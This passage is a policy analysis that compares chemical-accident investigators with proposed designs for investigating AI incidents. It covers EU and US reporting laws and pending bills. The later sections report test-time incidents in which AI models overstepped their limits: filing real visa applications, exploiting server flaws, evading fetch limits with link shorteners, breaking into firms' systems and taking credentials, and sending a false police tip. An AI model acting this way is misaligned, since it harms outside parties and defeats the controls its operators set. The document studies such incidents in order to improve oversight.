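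Still, the difference between the task group and the board suggests that regulators may ask for less when they work out requirements with industry. The task group understood fuel depots and acted quickly, but only the board, which had an independent chair, demanded automatic systems. The task group may have held back because of cost, or because it wanted more time to study the technology.

Regulators also find it easier to carry out recommendations aimed at companies than to publicise those aimed at themselves. HSE helped to produce public guidance on the depot recommendations within a few years, but the board's review of the regulators was still secret in 2011. An independent board can publish its recommendations to a regulator immediately, though the CSB's experience with OSHA shows that the regulator may then ignore them.

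### Why acceptance rates cannot rank the three designs

| Figure | Result | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| CSB, all recommendations to November 2026 | 88% closed, including some refused or no longer applicable | CSB board |
| CSB, all recommendations to January 2017 | 66% carried out acceptably | CSB board |
| Dutch Safety Board, investigations from 2018 to 2022 | 85% followed, judged mainly from what recipients wrote or said | Berenschot |
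| Dutch Safety Board, five cases highlighted for 2025 | 19% followed and 50% partly followed | Dutch Safety Board |
| HSE | No comparable figure | – |

The gap between the two Dutch results is probably larger than the gap between the American and Dutch systems. Comparing the CSB's 88 per cent with the Dutch Board's 19 per cent would mostly show differences in how the two figures were produced. The Dutch Board itself uses two scales. It grades aviation responses as adequate, partially adequate or not adequate, under criteria that European accident investigators share, and uses different terms for rail and shipping.

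A body's score also depends on what it asks for. In May 2026, after a fatal explosion at a food colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, the CSB asked a supplier to add the temperature at which its sugar decomposes to its safety data sheets. The CSB has already closed that request as acceptably carried out. In March 2003, it asked the organisation behind the International Fire Code to tighten the rules for sites without staff around the clock. The CSB's *Recent Recommendation Status Updates* still listed that recommendation as open more than 23 years later. The code affects far more sites than one supplier's data sheets, but the two recommendations count equally in the score.

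Whether a recommendation counts as followed can depend on its wording. The Dutch Safety Board asked the infrastructure minister to press other North Sea countries to change international frameworks on shipping safety. The minister did so, so the Board counted the recommendation as followed, even though the frameworks might not change. The Board also asked two aviation bodies to keep certain air traffic control recordings for 30 days instead of 24 hours. Both started work on this, but the Board graded their responses as only partially adequate because the rules might not change.

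A board that cared too much about its acceptance rate could raise it by asking for less. The campaign group PEER accused the CSB of something close to this in *Decline in Number and Scope of CSB Report Recommendations* (2018), which compared the agency's work under two chairpersons. A decline in number proves little, because fewer recommendations can also mean better ones, but a body that never meets resistance is probably not asking for anything difficult.

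### Did any of this prevent accidents?

None of these follow-up figures measures accidents. The CSB acknowledged in its 2022 report that it had not designed its survey to determine the impact of its recommendations, and that determining the impact would require baseline data on how often chemical accidents happen. Its strategic plan includes measures such as site visits, finished reports and views of safety videos (more than 70 million by September 2025), but sets no target for accidents.

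A study would have to separate the effect of a recommendation from everything else that changes the accident rate. Plants open and close, equipment ages, companies change how much they produce, and insurers and regulators make their own demands. Disasters are also so rare that a British depot could go 20 years without an explosion like Buncefield's whether or not it had fitted an automatic shut-off.

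Smaller events would be more useful because they are more common. Researchers could count how often tanks fill past their safe level at depots with and without automatic shut-offs, or how much escapes from a broken pipe at plants with and without remotely operated valves. They would still have to allow for the chance that careful companies install such equipment first.

Facility owners in the United States have had to report serious chemical releases to the CSB since March 2020, and they had reported more than 555 by the end of September 2025. These reports are the start of a national baseline, but if the yearly number rises, it may be because more owners have learned that they have to report.

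## Who investigates AI incidents today?

When a tank ruptures at an American chemical plant, the owner reports it, the CSB may investigate why it happened, and OSHA or EPA can order changes. Laws on AI incidents mostly just require companies to report certain incidents to a government office. The companies usually investigate the causes themselves and choose what to fix. According to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the leading AI companies largely control both the investigation and what the public learns from it. They give some access to outside evaluators such as METR and Redwood Research, but decide what the evaluators can examine, on what terms and for how long.

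Under this arrangement, Total would have written the only full account of why its tank at Buncefield overflowed. The company knew the depot well and could question its own staff, and its account might have been honest. But outsiders could not have checked it, and Total was facing prosecution.

| | Who receives reports | Deadline | Who investigates the cause | Who can act on the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
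| EU, high-risk systems | National authorities | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider | National authorities can order changes or a recall |
| EU, most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | The provider | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Not specified | The attorney general can seek fines |
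| New York, from January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Not specified | The attorney general can seek fines |
| US federal government | Federal officials, at the White House's demand | Immediately | The developer, under voluntary guidance | No agency has a power made for this |

None of these regimes creates an independent investigator. European authorities come closest because they can examine an AI system themselves, but they also enforce the rules, as HSE does.

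### Europe's deadlines

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents, but not near misses, to the authority in the country where they happened. The provider is usually the company that developed the system. High-risk systems include software for hiring, credit scoring and running water or electricity networks. An incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

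The provider must report as soon as it establishes a likely link between its system and the harm, and at the latest within the deadlines in the table, which run from the day it learns of the incident. The first report can be incomplete. The provider then has to investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the problem. Until it has told the authority, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The valve at the fertiliser plant presents the same problem, because only one investigator can be the first to cut it open.

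The authority has seven days after the report to take appropriate measures, which can include ordering the provider to withdraw the system. It can also demand documents and, in some circumstances, the source code. It could therefore investigate the incident thoroughly itself, but the Act does not require it to do so or to publish an account of the cause.

In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys. They did not postpone Article 73, which was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but it will probably have little practical effect until the rules that define a high-risk system apply.

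Since August 2025, a separate rule has required the companies behind the most powerful general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots and AI agents, to document serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which most of the large American developers signed, sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days. It allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The code also asks the company for a root-cause analysis.

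The Commission can demand information from these companies and test their models, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine them. An engineer who talks to the Commission is therefore talking to the organisation that might fine her employer, as a mechanic is when he talks to HSE.

### Three American states

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with fires and earthquakes. In each report, they must give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly in plain language and state whether it involved their internal use of a model.

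The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. A developer that loses control of a model has to report it only if someone dies or is injured. The developer must also report a model that deceives it to escape its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If an agent broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone, the incident might not qualify.

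California's Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports, which the public cannot obtain under the state's open-records law. From January 2027, the office will publish an annual summary without company names. The summary may reveal patterns, but another developer could not learn from it exactly which safeguard failed and why.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also requires an annual independent audit. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety procedures, but a company that follows them can still have an accident.

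*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that these three laws don't specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence a developer must keep. This omission is serious because, while steel from a ruptured tank will still be there next month, a company may routinely delete the records of what an AI agent did.

Short deadlines are also less useful than they seem, because the clock starts only when the company discovers the incident or decides that it qualifies. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the government's social services agency. OpenAI learned of the breach in August. Australia's prime minister said the company did not notify him until September 10, when it sent its findings to a general government inbox, as Johnson reported. A 72-hour deadline might have led OpenAI to notify the government sooner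 after discovering the breach, but only better monitoring would have led to an earlier discovery.

### What the White House has asked for

The federal government had no general process for reporting AI incidents when Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that a model it was testing had filed visa applications on a real government website. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by demanding that developers immediately disclose any incident involving their models and promptly repair the damage. At its first formal meeting soon afterwards, the task force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

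Congress has not passed a law to back up this demand, so it is unclear what penalty a company would face for staying silent, though companies still have good reasons to stay on good terms with the White House.

The Pentagon is an awkward choice because it uses commercial AI models and wants better ones, so it has an interest in the companies' progress as well as their safety. Britain's Department of Energy had a similar conflict of interest over Piper Alpha. The Pentagon may also want to keep some incidents secret for military reasons, which would prevent other developers from learning from them.

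The day after Michael's appointment, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents that happen while companies train or test advanced AI agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence and protects government networks; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian organisations defend their networks.

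The agencies defined a "super intelligence control incident", using the administration's preferred term for advanced AI. It occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator set up to limit the task or preserve human oversight. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss falls short of an incident but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The guidance covers far more than California's law, and a company that followed it would report many events to the agencies that it could legally keep to itself.

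The definition excludes incidents caused primarily by an adversary, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. The distinction makes sense because the remedies differ. But a company may not know at first whether an agent acted on its own or followed hidden instructions, so it has to investigate before it can classify the incident.

The three agencies advise companies to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agent did and keep logs that are hard to tamper with. An agent that breaks out of its test environment might reach the computers that store the logs, so the company needs to be sure neither the agent nor an employee has altered them. The company should then investigate the root cause, write an after-action report and strengthen its controls before it restarts the system.

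A CSB investigator would recognise most of these steps, but the company takes them itself and can leave out whatever embarrasses it. Its engineers can probably work out which setting let an agent reach the internet. They will find it harder to write that their chief executive rushed the test to beat a competitor, although under the OECD's principles on chemical accidents, investigators should look for this kind of pressure.

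Hoefer also noted that a candid report could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer trying to prevent the next incident. Dutch law deals with this problem by keeping what the Dutch Safety Board collects out of court. Voluntary guidance cannot change the rules of evidence, so the three agencies could not offer American companies the same protection.

### Can existing law do the job?

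Some Republicans and industry groups think the government should use the laws it has before it passes new ones. At a House Oversight Committee hearing on December 2, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could do more against deceptive AI products (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). The committee was discussing a series of hacks by AI agents, including a break-in by OpenAI and Anthropic models at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI software.

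Prosecutors would have trouble with many of these cases. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, requires that a person intended to enter a computer without authorisation. In many of the reported hacks, nobody asked the agent to break in. An enforcement investigation could therefore end quickly and leave the cause unexplained.

Chilson also said that the Hugging Face incident and others like it "trace back to human decisions", because people designed the test environments, issued the passwords and set the objectives. He was arguing that the law should hold operators responsible for such choices. His point is also a good argument for a safety investigation, in which investigators would ask why competent people made those choices and whether other companies are making them too.

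Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, objected that a regulation can take two or three years to develop, by which time the technology will have changed. This is a reasonable worry about detailed rules, but much less of a problem for an investigation board, which does not write rules and can examine the technology as it exists at the time of each incident.

### What happened to the Cyber Safety Review Board?

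The United States used to have something close to a safety investigator for software, the Cyber Safety Review Board. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set it up in February 2022 as an advisory body to investigate serious cyber incidents and advise government and industry. Its members were government officials and private experts, and one of its early cases concerned the hacker group Lapsus$, according to ExecutiveGov.

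In 2024 the board published its findings on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service. It concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and strongly criticised the company's security culture. This is evidence that outsiders can find the organisational causes of a software incident, and that a government panel will criticise one of the world's largest companies by name.

But the board had obvious weaknesses. It could not issue subpoenas, so it depended on companies to cooperate. Its members worked part-time, and some had jobs at technology companies. The deputy chair, for example, was a senior security executive at Google, which competes with Microsoft. The Dutch Safety Board accepted a similar risk of conflicts of interest on its Citrix committee, but it had permanent staff to investigate.

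The Cyber Safety Review Board also had no statute of its own. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have given it one but kept it inside the department. Congress did not pass the bill. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese government-backed hacking campaign against telecommunications companies. Four Democratic senators wrote to the homeland security secretary that the board was vital to national security.

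The cyber board was still vacant in November 2026, when Microsoft's email service failed for most of a day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide, and a classified NSA network went offline, all within six days (Hanson, 2026, *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*). Microsoft wrote its own account of the failure. The FAA investigated alongside L3Harris, a contractor that had been installing a router at one of the sites linked to the problem.

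Officials did not tie any of these failures to hackers, so the Cyber Safety Review Board might not have taken the cases even with a full membership. President Trump's administration stopped the board's work without needing a vote in Congress, which has kept the CSB open against his wishes.

### Bills for an investigation board

In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill that most resembles the CSB's statute. His Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations would have five members, no more than three of them from one party. The president would nominate them and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms. The board could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers, malware analysts and specialists in digital evidence.

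The board would examine hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure, near misses, weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal regulation. The bill would keep these reviews separate from enforcement, and the board would not assign legal fault or liability. It could therefore criticise a regulator, and the ability to do so is one of the CSB's main strengths.

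Markey's board could also share the CSB's main weakness. A president who disliked the board could leave its seats empty, as three of the CSB's five are now. Fixed terms may not offer much protection either, because in June 2026 the Supreme Court sharply reduced Congress's power to shield agency officials from dismissal. Congress could at least keep the board in existence and fund its staff.

The board's scope is narrow too. An AI system that gave thousands of patients the wrong dose would fall outside it unless the cause was a hack. Even the break-in at Hugging Face might not qualify for its own investigation, since the victim was a private website, although the board could perhaps study it as a supply-chain problem.

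Lawmakers from both parties proposed another board in November, as *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported during the series of outages. Support from both parties gives this proposal a better chance than Markey's. A "review board" sounds like a successor to the Cyber Safety Review Board, and how much it could achieve would depend on whether it had the powers that board lacked, especially subpoena power and a firm basis in statute. A duty to publish would also matter, because a report that only officials can read does not help other developers.

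### Bills for reporting and testing

Most of the other proposals would give the government more information without creating anyone to investigate it.

| Bill | Main task | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act | Investigate hacks by AI agents | A new independent board |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Collect reports within seven days | The Commerce Department |
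| FRONTIER Act | Collect reports within 72 hours; suspend dangerous models | The Commerce Department |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Collect reports; have evidence preserved; order shutdowns | DHS |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Prepare tests for models before release; run a voluntary incident database | A board inside NIST, with NIST and the NSA |

Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June, developers would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. The Commerce Department would decide which models to cover after consulting developers and other experts. It would have 48 hours to report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders and committee chairs, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Those reports would rely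 mostly on the developers' own accounts.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the more ambitious FRONTIER Act in July. It would also require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Developers would have to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, any loss of control, and any case of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, even if nobody was harmed. The bill would override the reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois.

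The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model, even one that a company uses only internally, after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill sets the threshold for a catastrophe at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A suspension order could last 45 days at first and then 90, and violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

The proposed FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department no subpoena power and no right to demand documents about an incident. The initial report would need only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, though the department could ask for more in later regulations. An HSE inspector can stop dangerous work and find out why it was dangerous, whereas Commerce could switch off a model but would have to rely largely on the developer to explain what had gone wrong.

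The AI Kill Switch Act would fill part of this gap by making companies preserve forensic records, including model weights and telemetry (the data a system records about its own operation). Companies would also report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, according to the office of Rep. Lieu, who supports the bill. Access to the exact version of the model involved in an incident would greatly help investigators, because developers change their models often and a newer version might not fail in the same way.

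Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would create a board with a different job, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, inside NIST. Several federal agencies would choose some of the members, and the Secretary of Commerce would add outside experts, including people who work for AI developers. Members would serve up to three years and could be reappointed once.

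This board would work out how to test models for dangerous capabilities, and recommend good practice on matters such as cybersecurity and preventing employees from misusing their access. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a powerful new model at least 21 days before releasing it, or face fines of at least $100,000 a day. NIST would separately run a database where companies and researchers could voluntarily report incidents.

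Testing a model before release is closer to HSE staff reviewing a plant's safety report than to investigating an accident. It can prevent harm that no investigator could undo. It would do less to prevent hacks like the recent ones led by AI agents, many of which happened while companies were still testing their models. If a testing board's methods had failed to detect the problem behind an accident, the board would have a conflict of interest and be a poor choice to investigate the cause.

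The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any of these bills that have not passed by then. House Democrats have promised to start their own investigations of AI companies in January. A congressional committee can subpoena witnesses and publish its findings, so it may uncover a lot. But its members want to hold companies to account, often in televised hearings, and engineers advised by lawyers will probably tell them no more than they have to.

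## How would each design handle an AI incident?

The 20 visa applications that an Anthropic model filed with the US State Department in 2026 are a good test case for the designs. They did almost no damage, so a court would have little to do. A safety investigator would still want to examine them, like a near miss in a chemical plant, because the next event with the same cause could be much worse.

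### Twenty visa applications

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, covers four kinds of behaviour by the company's AI model, Claude: submitting a sensitive form on a real website, exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reaching data restricted by a token or fee requirement, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on the pages it could fetch. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact. Some involved the websites of federal, state and local agencies, and the company had briefed the White House and notified each agency. It named none of the organisations and kept the details short, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

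Much of what the public knows about the visa applications therefore comes from officials. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, cited a State Department official who said the model had filed one application in May and 19 in August through the form on the department's public website. The department processed none of them, and the official said nobody had hacked its systems. According to Hoefer, the model should have filled in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found and submitted the real one. Anthropic discovered the applications in late September and told the department on October 8, about five months after the first filing.

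An investigator would probably spend more time on the test than on the form, asking why a model in a practice exercise could reach the live internet and why nobody at Anthropic noticed the application in May, three months before the other 19. That application was a warning, much like the near misses at the fertiliser company's sister plant.

She would also ask whether other organisations tested models in the same way, and at least one did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran on the model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as it normally did in cyber tests, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In nine of the 43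 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

Live internet access was thus a little like the plant's single valve, a normal arrangement that more than one organisation trusted. AISI has since stopped enabling it as standard in cyber tests, and Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

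### Four ways to investigate it

None of the four arrangements below exists for AI in the form described. The table and the paragraphs after it are inferences from how the CSB, the Dutch Safety Board, HSE and the Buncefield board work, based on the assumption that lawmakers would copy those bodies' powers closely.

| | AI-only board | AI unit in a multi-sector board | AI regulator | Regulator with a temporary board |
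|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is told | The board, if its reporting rule covers events without injuries | The board, if its reporting rule covers AI | The regulator | The regulator, since the board does not exist yet |
| Who secures the logs and the model | The board, by subpoena | The board, probably with hired specialists | The regulator's inspectors | The regulator's inspectors |
| Can staff speak without fear of prosecution? | Only partly | Yes, in what they tell the board | They have some protection for themselves, none for colleagues | As with the regulator alone |
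| Who examines the government's part | The board | The board | The regulator, including its own part | The regulator, then the board's independent members |
| What is published | A full report, perhaps with an early update | A full report with the parties' comments | Perhaps a safety alert or a notice of a penalty | Progress reports and recommendations, with some findings held back for any trial |

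An AI-only board modelled on the CSB might never hear about the visa applications, because 20 unprocessed forms would not be harmful enough to report under a rule like the CSB's. Lawmakers would need a wider definition of an incident. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) already has one, and its examples of control incidents include an agent that contacts outsiders without authorisation.

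Once it learned of the incident, the board could subpoena the test settings and the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did. It might not open a full investigation into the visa applications alone, but it could study them together with the false homicide tip that another Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July, and ask why the company's models kept contacting real institutions.

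The engineer who set up the test would have some reason to be careful with this board, and she would probably bring a lawyer. Under the CSB's statute, regulators could see the board's records, and a prosecutor might use them. Curi and colleagues reported that the White House's Super Intelligence Force called the events "unauthorized and fraudulent" and told companies to cooperate fully with law enforcement.

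She could speak most freely to an AI unit in a multi-sector board with Dutch rules. If she admitted skipping a check, no court could use her statement to convict her or her manager. The board could also ask the State Department why its website accepted the applications, and whether anyone there had noticed them.

But this unit would be small, and the developer might not think of calling it. It would need its own reporting rule and regular contact with developers to avoid the trouble the Dutch had reaching software companies over Citrix. The obvious US host is the NTSB, but Congress would have to extend its remit beyond transport.

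An AI regulator could act fastest. On the day Anthropic reported the filings, an inspector might forbid the company from running such tests with live internet access, and the regulator could then check every other developer. Such a ban would need a broader power than HSE has, because HSE can issue a prohibition notice only where there is a risk of serious injury.

The regulator would be less certain to tell the public anything. If it waited for a conviction before speaking, as HSE often does, it might never speak, because an incident that did so little harm might not lead to a prosecution. The case could end with a letter to the company. The regulator would also have a reason not to dwell on its own role if it had known that developers tested models on the live internet and had not objected.

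Ministers or regulators would not appoint a temporary board over 20 visa applications. They might appoint one after a long series of incidents, but by then some of the evidence would be months old. An AI regulator would have to secure the logs as quickly as HSE secured the Buncefield site, without knowing that outsiders would later examine its work. The board would probably contribute most by getting facts published early, as Lord Newton's board did.

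The government played only a small part in the visa case, as the owner of a website, but a much larger one in the AISI case, where its institute chose to leave internet access on. AISI published a report on the incident in August 2026. Anthropic published its assessment in October alongside what it called an independent report, which is on AISI's website. That report may well be independent of Anthropic, but a reader who wants to know whether AISI was careless would prefer one from another body. Either of the permanent boards could write it, but an AI regulator that relied on AISI for its testing could not easily do so.

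### What happens to the evidence

An explosion is obvious to everyone nearby, but the victims of an AI agent may not know that anything has gone wrong. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into several companies' systems during tests. Fortune (2026) reports that none of the affected organisations had detected the break-ins before Anthropic told them. In one case, 15 real systems installed a software package that was online for about an hour. One of those systems was a security company's malware scanner, which Claude used to obtain the company's credentials.

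The developer may therefore hold the only complete evidence and still miss some of it. Anthropic overlooked a set of transcripts in its first search and found them in August, while collecting material for the outside evaluator METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude itself reviewed.

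That was a serious effort, and it may have been the only practical way to read so much. An outside investigator would still want to test how well Claude judges records of its own behaviour, and to know how long the company keeps transcripts, because a later search can't find incidents in deleted ones.

Such material is hard to get without legal powers. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered questions about the July incidents. The questions included what instructions the models had received, what their written reasoning showed, and whether anyone had warned the company beforehand.

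All this favours a permanent body with legal powers over a temporary board. A regulator also has one advantage over an independent board, because it can make developers keep their logs before anything goes wrong. An independent board could only recommend this, unless lawmakers wrote the requirement into its statute.

In one respect, though, AI investigators could have better evidence than the CSB ever gets, because they could rerun the incident. With the exact version of the model and a sealed copy of the State Department's website, an investigator could repeat the visa exercise hundreds of times, whereas nobody can refill Tank 912 to see what happens. She could make the practice form fail to load in half the runs, then count how often the model looked for the real one in each half. She could also change the instructions to see whether a clearer warning would have stopped it.

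This needs secure computers and people who know how to run such experiments. An AI-only board or a well-funded regulator could employ these people permanently, but a three-person unit in a multi-sector board would have to bring in most of them from outside.

### One model in many places

A flaw in a widely used model can be present in hospitals, banks and ministries at once and may cause a different kind of harm in each, whereas an ammonia leak affects one plant and its neighbours.

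A multi-sector board could investigate the flaw in all these places without first arguing over whether a wrong dose was an AI incident or a medical accident. An AI-only board could more easily see that the same model was behind several odd events, but it would have to share many cases with the bodies that already investigate hospitals or trains. On balance, this favours the multi-sector board when the harm happens among a model's users. The AI-only board seems better placed to investigate a failure inside a developer's own tests, such as the visa applications.

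Neither has much power abroad. The Dutch Safety Board can compel a Dutch hospital to answer its questions, but it can do little to compel a developer in San Francisco. International rules set out which country investigates an air accident and who else may take part, and they allowed Ukraine to hand the MH17 investigation to the Netherlands. No similar rules exist for AI, so for now a body in the United States, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, would have much better access than one in Europe, whichever design it followed.

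### Models change faster than reports

An AI developer may replace a model several times before a board like the CSB or the Dutch Safety Board finishes its report. The January incident that Anthropic found in August involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By then, AISI had tested Mythos 5 and published its report on what went wrong.

This difference favours a regulator, which can order a change while people are still using the model. A board can partly make up for its slowness by publishing early findings, as the CSB did after the Longview rupture. It would also need to keep a copy of the old model, or require the developer to keep one.

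Still, the reasons for an incident often last longer than the model. If Anthropic gave its models live internet access because that was a quicker way to build a realistic test, it would be tempted to test a new model with the same open connection. Anthropic cut live web access within weeks of finding the visa applications, much faster than any board could have recommended it. That left an outsider to find out why nobody had done so earlier and whether other developers had done so too. A report on those questions would still be useful a year later.

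### When publishing is dangerous

An account of how an AI agent got into a server may help people break into similar servers as well as protect them, whereas an account of a leaking ammonia valve mostly helps people who want to replace theirs. Anthropic gave this risk as a reason for not naming the organisations in its October report, but the Super Intelligence Force told Anthropic that it expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public". The two positions are hard to reconcile, particularly since some of the organisations were government agencies.

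A regulator with security-cleared staff could handle such details safely, as agencies like the NSA routinely do. But officials who can keep findings secret for security reasons can also hide embarrassing ones. Britain's regulators held back the Buncefield review even though hacking was not a concern.

So this difference favours having a regulator store the evidence and an independent board decide what to publish. The board could first warn the owner of a vulnerable system, set a deadline for the repair, and publish afterwards, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws. In the visa case, the board could describe the failed practice form and the missing monitoring straight away, since neither would help an attacker much.

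### What researchers propose

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, proposed an independent investigator for AI well before the recent incidents. It examined how health care, transport and cybersecurity handle incidents. Health care had relied on voluntary reports, which missed incidents and produced data that nobody could properly compare. In transport, investigation boards identified root causes, which others could use to design safety measures.

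Dixon and Frase concluded that the United States needed an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. Companies would have to report certain events to it, anyone could report others voluntarily, and journalists and members of the public would have their own channel. Reports from the public would help the agency learn of a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, but they would help less in the Philadelphia case, because a detective who receives a false tip has no obvious way to know that an AI model wrote it. Anthropic noticed that tip about two months after the model sent it.

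Their evidence supports independence and root-cause analysis more than it supports a board for AI alone. The NTSB has the qualities they want even though it covers five kinds of transport.

In a 2024 report, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, called on the British government to set up its own AI incident system. According to ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system*, the system would coordinate the response to major incidents, investigate their root causes and watch for early signs of larger harms. The think tank worried that ministers would otherwise hear about new kinds of harm from the news. Such a system would be quicker to set up than a board with its own statute, but ministers would control it.

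Michelle Sipics of the Aspen Policy Academy, a training programme for people who work on public policy, has written a more modest plan for Utah. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lets companies try out AI tools with exemptions from some rules. Under her framework, officials, developers and industry experts would investigate together when a tool caused harm, and would look for root causes before anyone considered enforcement. Companies in the programme would sign a pledge to publish what they learned, according to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*

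Sipics took her model from aviation and health care. The NTSB also lets manufacturers help with the technical work, because they know their aircraft best, but its own staff and board members decide what the report concludes. Utah's framework has no such separate body. The office that granted the exemption and the company that asked for it would both help to investigate the result. For a state that wants to start soon and has a small budget, this is still much better than having no procedure, and the promise to publish would give outsiders something to check.

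*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) is closer to HSE's design. It treats the development of the most advanced AI as "security-critical", along with nuclear power, aviation and some life sciences research, because a failure in any of them could threaten national security. Developers would have a legal duty to report incidents with models already in use. A government agency would investigate and could then have the developer change its security and safety procedures.

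The proposal combines these tasks so that the agency can act quickly. If a model is helping someone attack a power grid, a recommendation that allows six months for a reply is of little use. However, the proposal deals with models after release, whereas the visa applications and the July break-ins happened in tests. The agency would also check procedures it had helped write, so it would have the same conflict of interest as HSE.

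The most systematic comparison is by Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). They studied how nine safety-critical industries report incidents and identified the choices a government has to make, such as who receives the reports, whether people can report anonymously, and what happens afterwards. They do not recommend one system for every purpose. They cover only harm that AI systems cause to safety or rights, not outside attacks on the systems.

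One design choice is whether a regulator should run the reporting system. In American aviation, pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power over their licences. They would probably tell less to the FAA, which issues those licences. Likewise, an AI engineer who noticed that a test was badly sealed might report it to a board but not to the office that could fine her employer.

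GovAI, a think tank on AI governance, recommended in 2026 that governments extend reporting to near misses and find ways to encourage early, candid reports, according to Hoefer. These aims can conflict, because a company that has to report every near miss to an enforcement agency will want its lawyers to read each report first, so the reports will arrive later and contain less. Keeping the reports out of court would help, and so would sending them to a body that cannot prosecute.

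### Objections to each design

An AI-only board that covered near misses as well as serious harm would more likely have too many cases than too few. Anthropic alone disclosed four break-ins, the visa applications and the false tip within a few months, and AISI's tests added nine runs with real effects. A board that investigated only disasters might have too little to do, because AI has so far produced nothing like Piper Alpha. Such a board could lose its best people before a disaster came.

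Like the existing boards, an AI incident board could summarise minor incidents and keep full investigations for events that revealed something new. If incidents became rare, a board as small as the CSB would be cheap to run, though AI specialists would cost more than chemical engineers.

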